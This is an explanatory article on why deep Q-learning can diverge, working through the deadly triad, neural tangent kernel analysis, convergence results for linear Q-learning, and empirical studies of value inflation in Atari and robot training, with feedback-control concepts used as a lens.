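# Why deep Q-learning can diverge, and how feedback controllers have been proposed to stabilise it

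## Deep Q-learning and feedback control: the basics

Q-learning lets a computer program learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The program uses the rewards it collects to keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in the long run. Chris Watkins introduced the method in 1989, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan published a proof that the estimates converge to the right values if the program stores each one separately in a table. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so that the method can work from camera images and other inputs too varied to list. The proof does not cover neural networks. The network trains on targets that it has partly computed itself, so an error in its output can cause an error in its training data, sometimes a larger one.

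Engineers dealt with loops like this long before machine learning researchers did. Feedback control is the study of how to use a measured error to make a correction, and of when that correction makes things worse. In recent years, several groups have used its tools by treating the training of a Q-network as the system to be controlled.

### States, actions and the Bellman equation

At each step the learning program, or agent, is in some state s. It takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s′, which may depend on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Later rewards count for less because the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

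Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of the discount factor γ with a corridor of three cells. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. At γ = 0, only the cell next to the bottom exit has any value. At γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth 1, because the agent can go up and still come back later, so the values don't favour going straight to the exit. At γ = 0.9, moving down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.73.

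Those numbers are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the predicted total discounted reward after taking that action there. Q\* stands for the Q-values under the best possible play from then on, and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′) ]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and E averages over what can happen next. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent that has Q\* needs no further planning because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

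### Why the table converges

The equation also gives a way to compute Q\*. Start with any table of guesses, put the guesses into the right-hand side, write down the results as the new table, and repeat. This is value iteration. Take two rooms, A and B. Staying in A pays 1 per step, staying in B pays 2, and moving between them pays 0. With γ = 0.9 and a table full of zeros, the sweeps go like this:

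| Sweep | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 1.71 | 14.58 |
| True values | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 16.2 | 0 |

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by exactly 0.9. Subtracting the Bellman equation from one sweep of the calculation shows why the error can never shrink by less. The reward appears in both and cancels, leaving γ times the average gap between two maxima, one over the guessed values and one over the true ones. Two maxima over the same actions cannot differ by more than the largest gap between individual entries, and averaging cannot widen that gap. So the new largest error is at most γ times the old one, from any starting table. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction.

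Convergence is slow when the horizon is long. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

Value iteration needs to know the odds of every transition. Q-learning uses samples instead. After one transition it computes the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

It then moves the entry a little way towards the target, Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ, where α is the learning rate. This is called bootstrapping, because the target contains another of the learner's own predictions. In Murphy's corridor, bootstrapping carries the reward back one cell per episode: after one episode the last cell has the value 1, after two the middle cell has 0.9, and after three the top cell has 0.81. A single δ depends partly on chance, since s′ might have been some other state. The Bellman residual is the average of δ over everything that can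 happen next, and this average is zero for every state and action only when Q = Q\*.

Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one way of acting from data gathered by another. Its target uses the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. With a table, Q-learning still converges to Q\*, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the learning rate shrinks suitably. But the convergence proof requires that updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged.

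### From a table to a network

A neural network breaks that condition because all its outputs depend on the same weights θ. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) fed a network the last four screens of an Atari game and had it output one Q-value for each possible action. With the same settings for every game, it beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. People have called this kind of network a deep Q-network, or DQN, ever since.

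The update for one transition is

θ ← θ + αδ∇Q(s,a)

where ∇Q(s,a) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, the direction that raises that output fastest. If δ is positive the prediction was too low, and the step raises it.

This update resembles gradient descent on the squared error ½δ², but it omits one of the gradient's two terms. The target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) also depends on θ, so true descent would follow δ(∇Q(s,a) − γ∇max Q(s′,a′)). Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2022), in *Deep Q-learning*, write out the missing term and note that the mainstream algorithms omit it because they run faster and more stably without it. Murphy calls the result a semi-gradient. If the target is treated as a constant, each step does descend a loss, but the loss changes from one step to the next. Mnih and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the targets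 are fixed before training begins.

The Q-learning update need not be the gradient of any smooth loss, as a two-state chain shows. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 ends the episode, and the learner updates both stored values equally often. On average, v₁ changes in proportion to r₁ + γv₂ − v₁, and v₂ in proportion to r₂ − v₂. If these were gradient steps on a smooth loss, the derivative of the change in v₁ with respect to v₂ would equal the derivative of the change in v₂ with respect to v₁. The former is proportional to γ and the latter is 0, so no such loss exists. The values still converge, v₂ to r₂ and v₁ to r₁ + γr₂. But without a loss to descend, the learner loses the usual guarantee of progress, and whether it makes progress depends on the problem.

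### Replay, target networks and double Q-learning

Nearly every practical version of deep Q-learning adds techniques to the basic update, and experience replay is the oldest of these. The agent stores its transitions in a buffer and trains on random draws from it. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames and drew 32 transitions at a time. They give three reasons for using replay. Each transition can serve many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive moments of play, and replay weakens the feedback loop between the policy and its data. For example, if the best action is currently "move left", new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and a small change in the weights can switch both the best action and the side the data come from. Because replayed data always come from older policies, replay only suits off-policy methods.

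A target network is a delayed copy of the Q-network that computes the targets, so that an update doesn't immediately shift its own target. The program copies the current weights θ into it at regular intervals during training, and the regression targets stay fixed between copies. Some versions instead keep the copy's weights as a slow moving average of θ.

Double Q-learning addresses a different problem, overestimation, which occurs even when Q-values are stored in a table. The maximum of several noisy estimates is on average higher than the true maximum. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5. The target includes this error, and bootstrapping spreads it to earlier states. Double Q-learning keeps two Q-functions, using one to choose the best next action and the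 other, whose errors are different, to estimate that action's value.

The two devices are easy to confuse because the usual deep version of double Q-learning uses the target network as its second Q-function. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that DQN overestimates substantially in some Atari games, and proposed this version, Double DQN, as the cure. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, later pulled the devices apart by listing every combination:

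| Method | Picks the next action | Supplies its value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network |
| Target Q-learning | delayed copy | delayed copy |
| Inverse double Q-learning | delayed copy | current network |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | current network | delayed copy |

A delayed copy of a network shares many of its errors, so Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from valuing it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two Q-functions that bootstrap from each other, each with its own target copy. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. Varga and colleagues call their benchmark "Double deep Q-learning", but they describe it as learning with a less frequently updated copy of the network, which is target Q-learning in the table above.

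### Where researchers use Q-learning in 2026

Atari remains the standard test bed, but much recent work is on robots. A common method starts with a large policy that imitates human demonstrations. The policy proposes candidate movements and a Q-function scores them. In *Mulligan* (2026), the robot executes the highest-scoring movement. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), by Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, it executes an average weighted towards the high-scoring movements. They froze the imitation policy and trained only the Q-function, on both failed and successful attempts. Over five rounds on a real two-armed robot, success rose from 40% to 90% at stacking cups and from 25% to 80% at inserting a wallet. Fine-tuning the policy on only its successful attempts stalled at 55% and 30%, respectively.

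The target bootstraps from the next movement in the data, with no maximum over alternatives, so this is not quite Q-learning as defined above. The team scores whole chunks of movement at once because long tasks amplify bootstrapping error.

Other systems let the Q-function choose directly among a few options. In *Q-OIL* (2026), the Q-function decides whether the gripper opens or closes, and a human supervisor takes over when the robot gets stuck. Robots often learn from logged data first. In *RetraQ* (2026), a robot that plugs in a phone charger starts with a Q-function trained offline, then improves it through its own attempts. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) extracts the starting Q-values from an imitation policy.

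Instability is a current concern in this work. *SCQ* (2026) notes that two strong recent systems have shown gains only on a small set of single-arm tasks, and attributes this mainly to unstable value estimates. It does not measure this cause, and the evidence would be just as limited if the systems had simply not been tested more widely.

### Feedback control

Cruise control is the standard everyday example of feedback control. The driver sets a speed, the speedometer measures the actual speed, and the difference between them is the error. A controller turns the error into a throttle setting, which changes the speed and therefore the error. The car is the plant, the standard term for the part of the system that the engineer wants to control (Simrock, 2007, *Control Theory*). This is a closed loop because the plant's output feeds back into its input. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because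 it heats for two minutes no matter how brown the bread is.

The gain, K, sets how strong the correction is. Suppose the car is e km/h below its set speed and each second the controller adds K times the error to the car's speed. One second later the error is (1−K)e. With K = 0.5 the error halves every second. With K = 1.5 the car overshoots by half the original error, then undershoots by a quarter, and eventually settles at the set speed. At K = 2 it alternates between too slow and too fast indefinitely. At K = 2.5 each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last, so the error keeps growing even though every correction is in the right direction.

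If the controller acts continuously instead, the error obeys de/dt = −Ke and decays to zero for every positive K. A program that takes steps of size α multiplies the error by 1 − αK at each step, so the error shrinks only if αK is between 0 and 2. Varga and colleagues, for instance, model Q-learning in continuous time, which amounts to assuming a vanishingly small learning rate. A loop that is stable in such a model can therefore still diverge in a real training run if the learning rate is too high.

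With several linked quantities, x becomes a list of numbers and a matrix A takes the place of the single factor. The behaviour then depends on the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not turn. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and mean rotation, which shows up as oscillation. Two tests follow:

- In continuous time, dx/dt = Ax dies away from every starting point exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. For a two-by-two matrix this means that the two diagonal entries sum to a negative number and the determinant is positive.
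- In discrete time, where each new x is A times the old one, the same holds exactly when every eigenvalue has size below 1.

The matrix for the two-state chain has rows (−1, γ) and (0, −1). Its diagonal sums to −2 and its determinant is 1, so it is stable. In the two-room example, once "move" is the best action in A and "stay" is the best in B, each sweep multiplies the errors in the rooms' values by a matrix with eigenvalues 0 and 0.9. The 0.9 is the factor by which the errors shrink in the table.

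Passing either test guarantees only that the error will eventually decay, but it can grow a good deal first. Both tests also assume that A stays the same. In Q-learning, A changes whenever a different action becomes the best one, as happened in room A between sweeps 2 and 3, and switching among matrices that each pass the test can still make the error grow.

Reinforcement learning already contains a feedback loop, in which the agent acts on the world and observes the result. The work on stabilising Q-learning concerns a second loop, inside training, where the plant (the system being controlled) is the set of Q-values and the error is a prediction error.

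### Four meanings of "unstable"

Papers on Q-learning use "unstable" for at least four outcomes, and a remedy for one of them can bring on another.

Divergence means that Q-values or weights grow without bound, like the car at K = 2.5. On a computer, they eventually become too large to represent, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues used as their criterion for divergence.

Value inflation is milder than unbounded divergence because the estimates rise far above any achievable return but stay finite. "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" reports Atari experiments in which rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 1/(1−0.99) = 100. The paper calls estimates above this limit "soft divergence".

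Oscillation means that the estimates, or the policy that depends on them, keep cycling without settling. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a game player whose best move flips between left and right, and whose training data shifts with it.

Last, learning can converge to a wrong answer, as the car example shows. If a hill slows the car by 2 km/h every second and K = 0.5, the error settles at 4 km/h, where the correction exactly cancels the effect of the hill. The loop is stable in the engineer's sense, but the car never reaches its set speed.

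None of the four corresponds exactly to bad behaviour by the agent. In the two-room table the policy is already right at sweep 3, when the largest Q-value is barely a quarter of its true size, and adding 50 to every entry would change no decision. Smaller errors can matter more, as at sweep 2, where a gap of 0.1 makes the agent stay in the wrong room. Faster convergence is not always better either. Lowering γ makes each sweep shrink the error faster, but it also changes the problem being solved, and with γ below 0.5 the best plan in room A becomes staying there for ever.

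## How a bootstrapped update becomes unstable

Divergence can occur even in a problem small enough to work out by hand. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states, one weight and no choice of actions.

### Two states and one weight

State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The learner has one adjustable weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. Setting w = 0 would make both estimates correct. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

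Suppose w = 1 and the learner trains only on the step from state 1 to state 2. Its estimate for state 1 is 1 and the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the TD error is 0.98 and the update raises w. But the target depends on w too, and it rises 1.98 times as fast as the estimate. After the update the gap is wider than before. In general the TD error is (2γ−1)w, the gradient of the estimate is 1, and the update is

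w ← w + α(2γ−1)w

With a learning rate of α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows from 1 to about 11,500 after 100 updates. If w starts negative, it diverges towards negative infinity. The weight w shrinks towards zero only when γ is below 0.5.

The car diverged at K = 2.5 because its corrections were too large, though in the right direction, so a smaller K would have prevented this. Here the correction is in the wrong direction, so a smaller α only slows the growth.

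Training on state 2 has the opposite effect. The estimate there is 2w, the target is 1.98w, the TD error is −0.02w and the gradient is 2, so w changes by −0.04αw. If a share d of the training data comes from state 1 and the rest from state 2, the average change is

αw(0.98d − 0.04(1−d)) = αw(1.02d − 0.04)

This is positive once d exceeds 0.04/1.02, or about 0.039. Four samples in a hundred from state 1 are enough to make the learner diverge. For other discount factors the threshold is 4(1−γ)/(3−2γ):

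| Discount factor | Planning horizon | w grows once state 1's share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | no share is enough |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.333 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.039 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.004 |

Long horizons are dangerous here because only state 2 pulls w back towards 0, and the strength of that pull is proportional to 1−γ.

### Why on-policy data is safe

On-policy data comes from the same process whose values the learner is estimating. In the example, an agent that follows the process leaves state 1 after one step and stays in state 2 forever, so state 1's share of the data falls towards 0 and w shrinks.

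It might seem that on-policy data helps only because state 1 is rare. A small change to the problem rules that out. Let state 2 lead back to state 1 with probability p, and otherwise to itself. In the long run state 1 now supplies a share p/(1+p) of the data, and the target for state 2 becomes γ((1−p)2w + pw). Adding up the two states' contributions gives an average change of

−αw(p + 4(1−γ))/(1+p)

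which shrinks w for every p and every γ below 1. At p = 1 the process alternates between the states, so half the data comes from state 1, and w shrinks by 0.52αw per update on average. In the original problem, the same half-and-half mixture makes w grow by 0.47αw. The difference is that each visit to state 1 now follows a step from state 2 to state 1. The target for that step is only 0.99w, well below the estimate of 2w, so training on it pulls w down hard.

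Let V and V′ be the estimated values of the current and next states, with all rewards at 0. Bootstrapping pushes the weights outwards in proportion to γ times the average of V·V′, and the learner's own estimate pulls them back in proportion to the average of V². With on-policy data, the current and next states have the same long-run distribution, so V and V′ have the same mean square. The average of V·V′ cannot exceed that mean square, so the outward push is at most γ times the pull. Training on state 1 alone breaks this equality, because V is always w and V′ is always 2w.

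Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved on this basis that TD learning converges with probability 1 when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the data comes from one endless run of the process. The one-weight example also goes back to them. Two of the theorem's assumptions limit its relevance to deep Q-learning. It requires the estimate to be linear in the weights, and they discuss a counterexample that shows why. It also assumes that the process never changes, whereas an agent that acts on its own estimates changes its data as it learns. For that case, Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that the weights may oscillate but cannot diverge under SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next.

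### The deadly triad

The one-weight example combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning. Removing any one of the three stops the divergence.

Without bootstrapping, the learner would train on the sum of the rewards that follow each state, which is 0, so both states would pull w towards 0 whatever their shares of the data. Without function approximation, the two values would be separate table entries, and training on state 1 alone would move its entry to 0.99 times the entry for state 2 and stop there. The result could be wrong if the entry for state 2 started out wrong, but it would not grow. The argument of the last few paragraphs covers the case without off-policy data.

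All three together make divergence possible but not certain. In the example, all three are present when d = 0.03, yet w still goes to 0.

Divergence can happen even when there are more weights than states. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the best-known example, in which several states all lead to the same one. Each state's value combines its own weight with one that all the states share, so the learner could represent any set of values exactly. Training on every state equally often still makes the weights diverge.

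Baird's remedy was to restore the part of the gradient that the usual update leaves out. In the one-weight example, training on state 1 then changes w by −α(2γ−1)²w, which always shrinks it. But training on state 2 changes w by only −0.0004αw, a hundredth of the usual amount. Learning is also slow in larger problems with long horizons. When the next state is random, the method also needs an average over next states, which a single sample does not supply. Mehta and Meyn (2026) add in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that true gradient descent can settle in the wrong place, as they found two local minima of the mean squared Bellman residual in a problem with two states and two actions.

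### What one update does to every Q-value

In the one-weight example it is easy to see how an update at one state moves the value of another. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the corresponding formula for any differentiable network. Let x and y stand for state-action pairs, and let ρ(x) be the share of the training data at x. Write T\*Q for the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with the current Q put into it, so that T\*Q − Q is the Bellman residual. Averaged over the data, the update to the weights is

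θ′ = θ + α Σ ρ(x) [T\*Q(x) − Q(x)] ∇Q(x)

with the sum running over all x. If the step is small, the output at any pair y changes by the gradient there times the change in the weights:

Q′(y) ≈ Q(y) + ∇Q(y)·(θ′ − θ)

Putting the first line into the second gives

Q′(y) ≈ Q(y) + α Σ [∇Q(y)·∇Q(x)] ρ(x) [T\*Q(x) − Q(x)]

The product ∇Q(y)·∇Q(x) is the neural tangent kernel, or simply the kernel. It measures how far an update at x moves the output at y. Collect the kernel's entries into a matrix K and the data shares into a diagonal matrix D, and the formula becomes

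Q′ = Q + αKD(T\*Q − Q)

Each factor corresponds to one part of the triad. K comes from function approximation, and its off-diagonal entries spread an update from one state-action pair to others. D comes from the data, so it reflects any mismatch between the data and the policy being evaluated. T\*Q comes from bootstrapping. For a table, K is the identity matrix, so an update changes only the pair it is made for. For a linear approximator, K is constant and the formula is exact, but for a neural network K changes during training and the formula holds only for small steps.

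In the one-weight example, K has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the residuals are 0.98w for state 1 and −0.02w for state 2. Multiplying out gives a change of αw(1.02d − 0.04) in the value of state 1 and twice that for state 2, as before.

The kernel also gives a simple test for a single transition. If the learner trains only on the step from x to x′, and the best next action stays the same, the TD error goes from δ to

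δ[1 − α(K(x,x) − γK(x′,x))]

The error grows whenever γK(x′,x) exceeds K(x,x), that is, when an update changes the next value enough to move the target further than the estimate. In the example, K(x,x) is 1 and K(x′,x) is 2.

Strong generalisation does not by itself cause divergence. If every entry of K were the same, each update would shift all the Q-values equally. The target would then move 0.99 times as far as the estimate, so the error would shrink, but slowly.

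This helps explain a result from van Hasselt and colleagues, who added a second weight u to the example, so that the two values became w(1+u) and w(2+u), and trained on both states equally often. The values shot up as if diverging, then fell and converged to 0. With γ = 0.99 and a small learning rate, u climbs to about 48. The multipliers on w are then about 49 and 50 instead of 1 and 2, so an update moves both values almost equally, and w decays.

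### A condition that guarantees stability

When does the update shrink the error for certain? Suppose the largest error anywhere in Q is e. For a pair i, the update made at i itself reduces the error, because T\*Q is within γe of the true value. It lowers the bound on the error at i by αK(i,i)ρ(i)(1−γ)e, provided that the learning rate is low enough to avoid overshooting. Updates at every other pair j leak into i through the kernel. The residual at j can be as large as (1+γ)e, since Q may be too high by e while T\*Q is too low by γe. The error is therefore sure to shrink if, for every i,

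(1−γ)K(i,i)ρ(i) > (1+γ) Σ |K(i,j)|ρ(j)

where the sum runs over all the other pairs j. This is in essence the condition that Achiam and colleagues proved, for a constant K and with αK(i,i)ρ(i) below 1. At γ = 0.99 the ratio (1+γ)/(1−γ) is 199. Each diagonal entry of the kernel, weighted by its share of the data, must outweigh the sum of all the off-diagonal entries in its row, weighted in the same way, by 199 to 1. With 1,000 state-action pairs and equal data on each, the average off-diagonal entry would have to be less than about five millionths of the diagonal one.

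Achiam and colleagues call this condition "extremely restrictive", and it is far from necessary. The bound assumes that all other pairs have the largest possible residual at once, and that all of these residuals push in the harmful direction. In the one-weight example, the condition requires d to be above 0.997 for state 1's row and below 0.010 for state 2's row. No value of d satisfies both, yet w goes to 0 for every d below 0.039.

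A matrix whose diagonal dominates to this degree is always invertible, but K is invertible only if the network has at least as many weights as there are state-action pairs. The condition therefore excludes any network smaller than the table it replaces. Knowing that a real network violates the condition doesn't help us predict whether it will diverge.

The analysis is more useful as a guide to causes. Achiam and colleagues drew four failure modes from it:

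- The learning rate is so high that the first-order formula no longer describes the update. Changes in the Q-values then bear little relation to the residuals.
- The formula still holds, but the learning rate is high enough for the Q-values to overshoot their targets. This is the car with too large a K.
- The network over-generalises. The kernel's off-diagonal entries are large, and updates at some pairs do damage at others.
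- The data has gaps. Values at missing pairs change only through generalisation, often wrongly, and bootstrapping spreads the errors to other pairs. The usual name for this is extrapolation error.

A lower learning rate fixes the first two problems but not the one-weight example, which combines the other two. When the learner trains only on state 1, state 2 is missing from the data, but the kernel still changes state 2's value. Achiam and colleagues describe the same loop in larger networks. A slight upward bias in the values of missing state-action pairs raises the targets, which raises the values of the trained pairs, and generalisation then raises the values of the missing pairs further.

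They proved the condition only for a fixed kernel. For a changing kernel, they showed that a sequence of different updates still converges if each shrinks the error, measured in the same norm, and all share one fixed point. But they doubt that the updates of ordinary networks meet this requirement. Their remedy, the PreQN algorithm, cancels the kernel's effect within each training batch and belongs with the matrix gains discussed later.

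### What the maximum over actions adds

Nothing so far has involved a choice of action. To bring one in, let the agent in state 2 either stay, with an estimated value of 2w, or leave, which ends the episode and has a value fixed at 0. Let the step out of state 1 pay a reward r, and train on that step alone. The target is now r + 0.99 max(2w, 0), and the update depends on the sign of w:

- For positive w, the best action is to stay, and w changes by α(r + 0.98w).
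- For negative w, the best action is to leave, and w changes by α(r − w).

Positive errors reinforce themselves and negative ones die out, because the maximum always selects the action with the highest estimate, and an inflated w raises the estimate for "stay" but not for "leave".

The maximum also changes how many resting points the learner has. If r = 1, both expressions are positive, so w keeps rising from any starting point and there is no resting point. If r = −1, there are two resting points, one at w = −1, which is the true value of state 1, and one at about 1.02. The weight converges to −1 if it starts below 1.02 and diverges if it starts above. Without the choice of leaving, the change would be α(r + 0.98w) for every w, so there would be exactly one resting point.

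In general, such a resting point is called a solution of the projected Bellman equation. An approximator can express only some Q-functions, and T\*Q usually lies outside that set. Q is a solution if it is the closest function to T\*Q that the approximator can express, measured by average squared difference over the data. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that a solution need not exist and need not be unique. Mehta and Meyn analysed the case of a single weight with features that are never negative and data from a fixed policy. They found the same possibilities as in the modified example: one stable solution, two solutions with divergence from some starting points, or no solution. They produced all three in one simple system at γ = 0.9 by changing a few of its parameters.

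With more weights, the maximum adds another difficulty because it makes Q-learning a switched system. The matrix that governs the Q-values changes whenever the highest-valued action changes, as in the two-room example. The target's policy changes at the same time, so data from one fixed policy cannot be on-policy for every policy the target uses.

### What researchers have proved for linear Q-learning

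Most of the theory concerns linear Q-learning, where Q is a weighted sum of fixed features and the kernel stays constant. Even in this simpler case, the guarantees are narrower than deep Q-learning's success might suggest.

One group of results assumes a fixed data-gathering policy and gives conditions that guarantee convergence. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) require the data to have good coverage of the greedy actions, those with the highest current Q-values. For any weighted sum of the features, the mean square over the actions in the data must be more than 2γ² times the mean square over the greedy actions, whatever weights determine which actions are greedy. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.96. If the features have the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only when γ is below 0.71, a horizon of three to four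 steps.

Melo and colleagues expect their condition to rarely hold in practice, and they stress that it is only sufficient. They have revised both the condition and the proof they presented in 2008, and the version given here is the corrected one. Later work that relies on the original version therefore needs checking.

Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, give a newer condition that matches the one-weight example more closely. In the matrix that governs the average change in the weights, each diagonal entry must be negative and outweigh the other entries in its row. For a fixed data-gathering policy, this guarantees that there is exactly one solution and that the weights converge to it. In the one-weight example the matrix is the single number 1.02d − 0.04, so the condition holds exactly when the share d is below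 0.039. The condition also covers Q-learning with a table.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. A penalty that pulls the weights towards 0 can always enforce it, but this changes the solution. With a table, for instance, the penalty amounts to a smaller discount factor. Convergence does not guarantee an optimal policy either. Lim and Lee construct a case in which their condition holds but the solution gives a suboptimal policy.

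Other researchers let the data-gathering policy follow the current Q-values. The policy usually favours the actions with the highest estimates but occasionally picks one at random. Once the weights are large, a scaling factor makes its preferences depend on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) describes the existence of a solution to the projected Bellman equation as an open problem outside very special cases, and proves that one exists for this kind of training.

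That scaling prevents divergence. Multiplying large weights by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy stays close to the greedy one however large the weights grow. The data is then nearly on-policy, and the updates pull the weights inward as they do in on-policy learning. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) proved that the average squared size of the weights falls at a known rate until it reaches a constant, without a target network, a replay buffer or a penalty on the weights.

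The guarantee holds only if random actions are rare enough and the preference for high estimates is strong enough. The learner must also train on its experience as it arrives, which standard deep Q-learning does not do. Even then, the guarantee is only that the weights end up in a bounded set, where they may settle or keep moving, whereas the entries of a table converge to Q\*.

Mehta and Meyn show that learning can still fail inside the bounded set. They note that with two or more weights, existing theory cannot rule out endless cycles. They also built a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, using two features that can represent the true Q-function exactly. Under the policy just described, this problem has two stable solutions, the true one and a false one. In 500 runs from the same starting weights, which they had chosen so that the runs would split about equally, roughly half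 went to each solution.

The false solution leads to a much worse policy. The problem uses costs to minimise instead of rewards, and the published transitions and costs imply that this policy has a total discounted cost of 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the best policy.

In this problem, collecting data with purely random actions works better. The true solution is then the only one left, and the learner reaches it from every starting point. But a fixed random policy caused the divergence in their one-weight problem. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why it works here, and they recommend training several times and keeping the best result.

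Another way to prevent divergence is to restrict the approximator. In the one-weight example, the value 2w causes divergence because it doubles any error in w. An approximator that only takes weighted averages of stored numbers cannot enlarge errors this way, because an average is never further off than the worst of its inputs. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) builds on this older idea. One map turns the stored numbers into Q-values, and another turns updated Q-values back into stored numbers. If neither map can enlarge the largest error, the whole update shrinks errors by at least the factor γ, as value iteration does with a table. Wang proves that the method converges even when the data comes from a single run under a fixed policy.

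The learner then converges to the best answer that the two maps allow, which may be some way from Q\*. Wang applies the method to the last layer of a neural network whose other layers are already trained and frozen. The proof does not cover training the other layers as well, because that would change the features during learning.

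## What goes wrong in deep networks

In the one-weight example, the error grows at every step without limit. Deep Q-networks rarely behave like that. Their Q-values often climb far above any achievable return, but they usually stay finite, and many fall back to realistic levels as training continues.

### How often Q-values blow up

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested for divergence in 2018 by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They varied the target (Q-learning, target Q-learning, inverse double Q-learning or double Q-learning), the number of steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly replay favoured transitions with large TD errors. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times on every game, for a total of about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames each. They counted a run as inflated if any Q-value went beyond the achievable limit of ±100.

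No run diverged outright, but values inflated in 61% of the runs with the plain Q-learning target, frequently passing a million. The rate was 33% for inverse double Q-learning, and lowest for target Q-learning and double Q-learning. Double Q-learning stayed near 10% at every network size. These counts include only runs whose values exceeded 100. Achievable values in most games are well below that, so the counts miss milder inflation.

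For the plain Q-learning target, the other choices mattered a great deal:

| Runs with the plain Q-learning target | Share that inflated |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step | 94% |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps | 21% |
| Small networks | 53% |
| Larger networks | 67% |
| Uniform replay | 52% |
| Replay that strongly favours large TD errors | 77% |

Bootstrapping after ten steps means adding up ten observed rewards before using the network's estimate, whose error is then multiplied by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. This would not stop the one-weight example from diverging, because each update there moves the next value twice as far as the current one, but it did stop most of the Atari runs from diverging. Perhaps the next value in a real network moves only slightly further than the current one, or perhaps a screen ten steps away is different enough that the update changes its value less.

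The result for network size went against the team's expectation. They had reasoned that a more flexible network would behave more like a table.

Most inflated values later dropped below 100 again, as they did in the two-weight version of the example. Scores were generally higher where values had stayed within the limit, but some plain Q-learning runs had values around 1,000 and still scored well, apparently because the errors left the ranking of the actions roughly intact. The best single setting used the plain Q-learning target with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. The link between inflation and low scores is only a correlation across settings, and one-step bootstrapping, for example, could cause both separately.

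*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) reports divergence in only 0.9% of its experiments. Both studies predate the practice of training very wide networks on heavily reused data, where divergence is a worse problem.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous. A program cannot compare infinitely many actions, so a second network, the actor, learns to propose actions with high Q-values, and the Q-network is called the critic. Their critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units, without normalisation. They stopped a run and counted it as failed when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸ or its average Q-value exceeded 10⁶ in magnitude. With four updates per step of experience, 31 of 64 runs failed on the walking task Walker2d, 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant, and none of 40 on three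 other tasks. With sixteen updates per step, all ten Walker2d runs failed. At that rate, the same program had no failures in 24 runs with a standard width of 256 units and smaller training batches.

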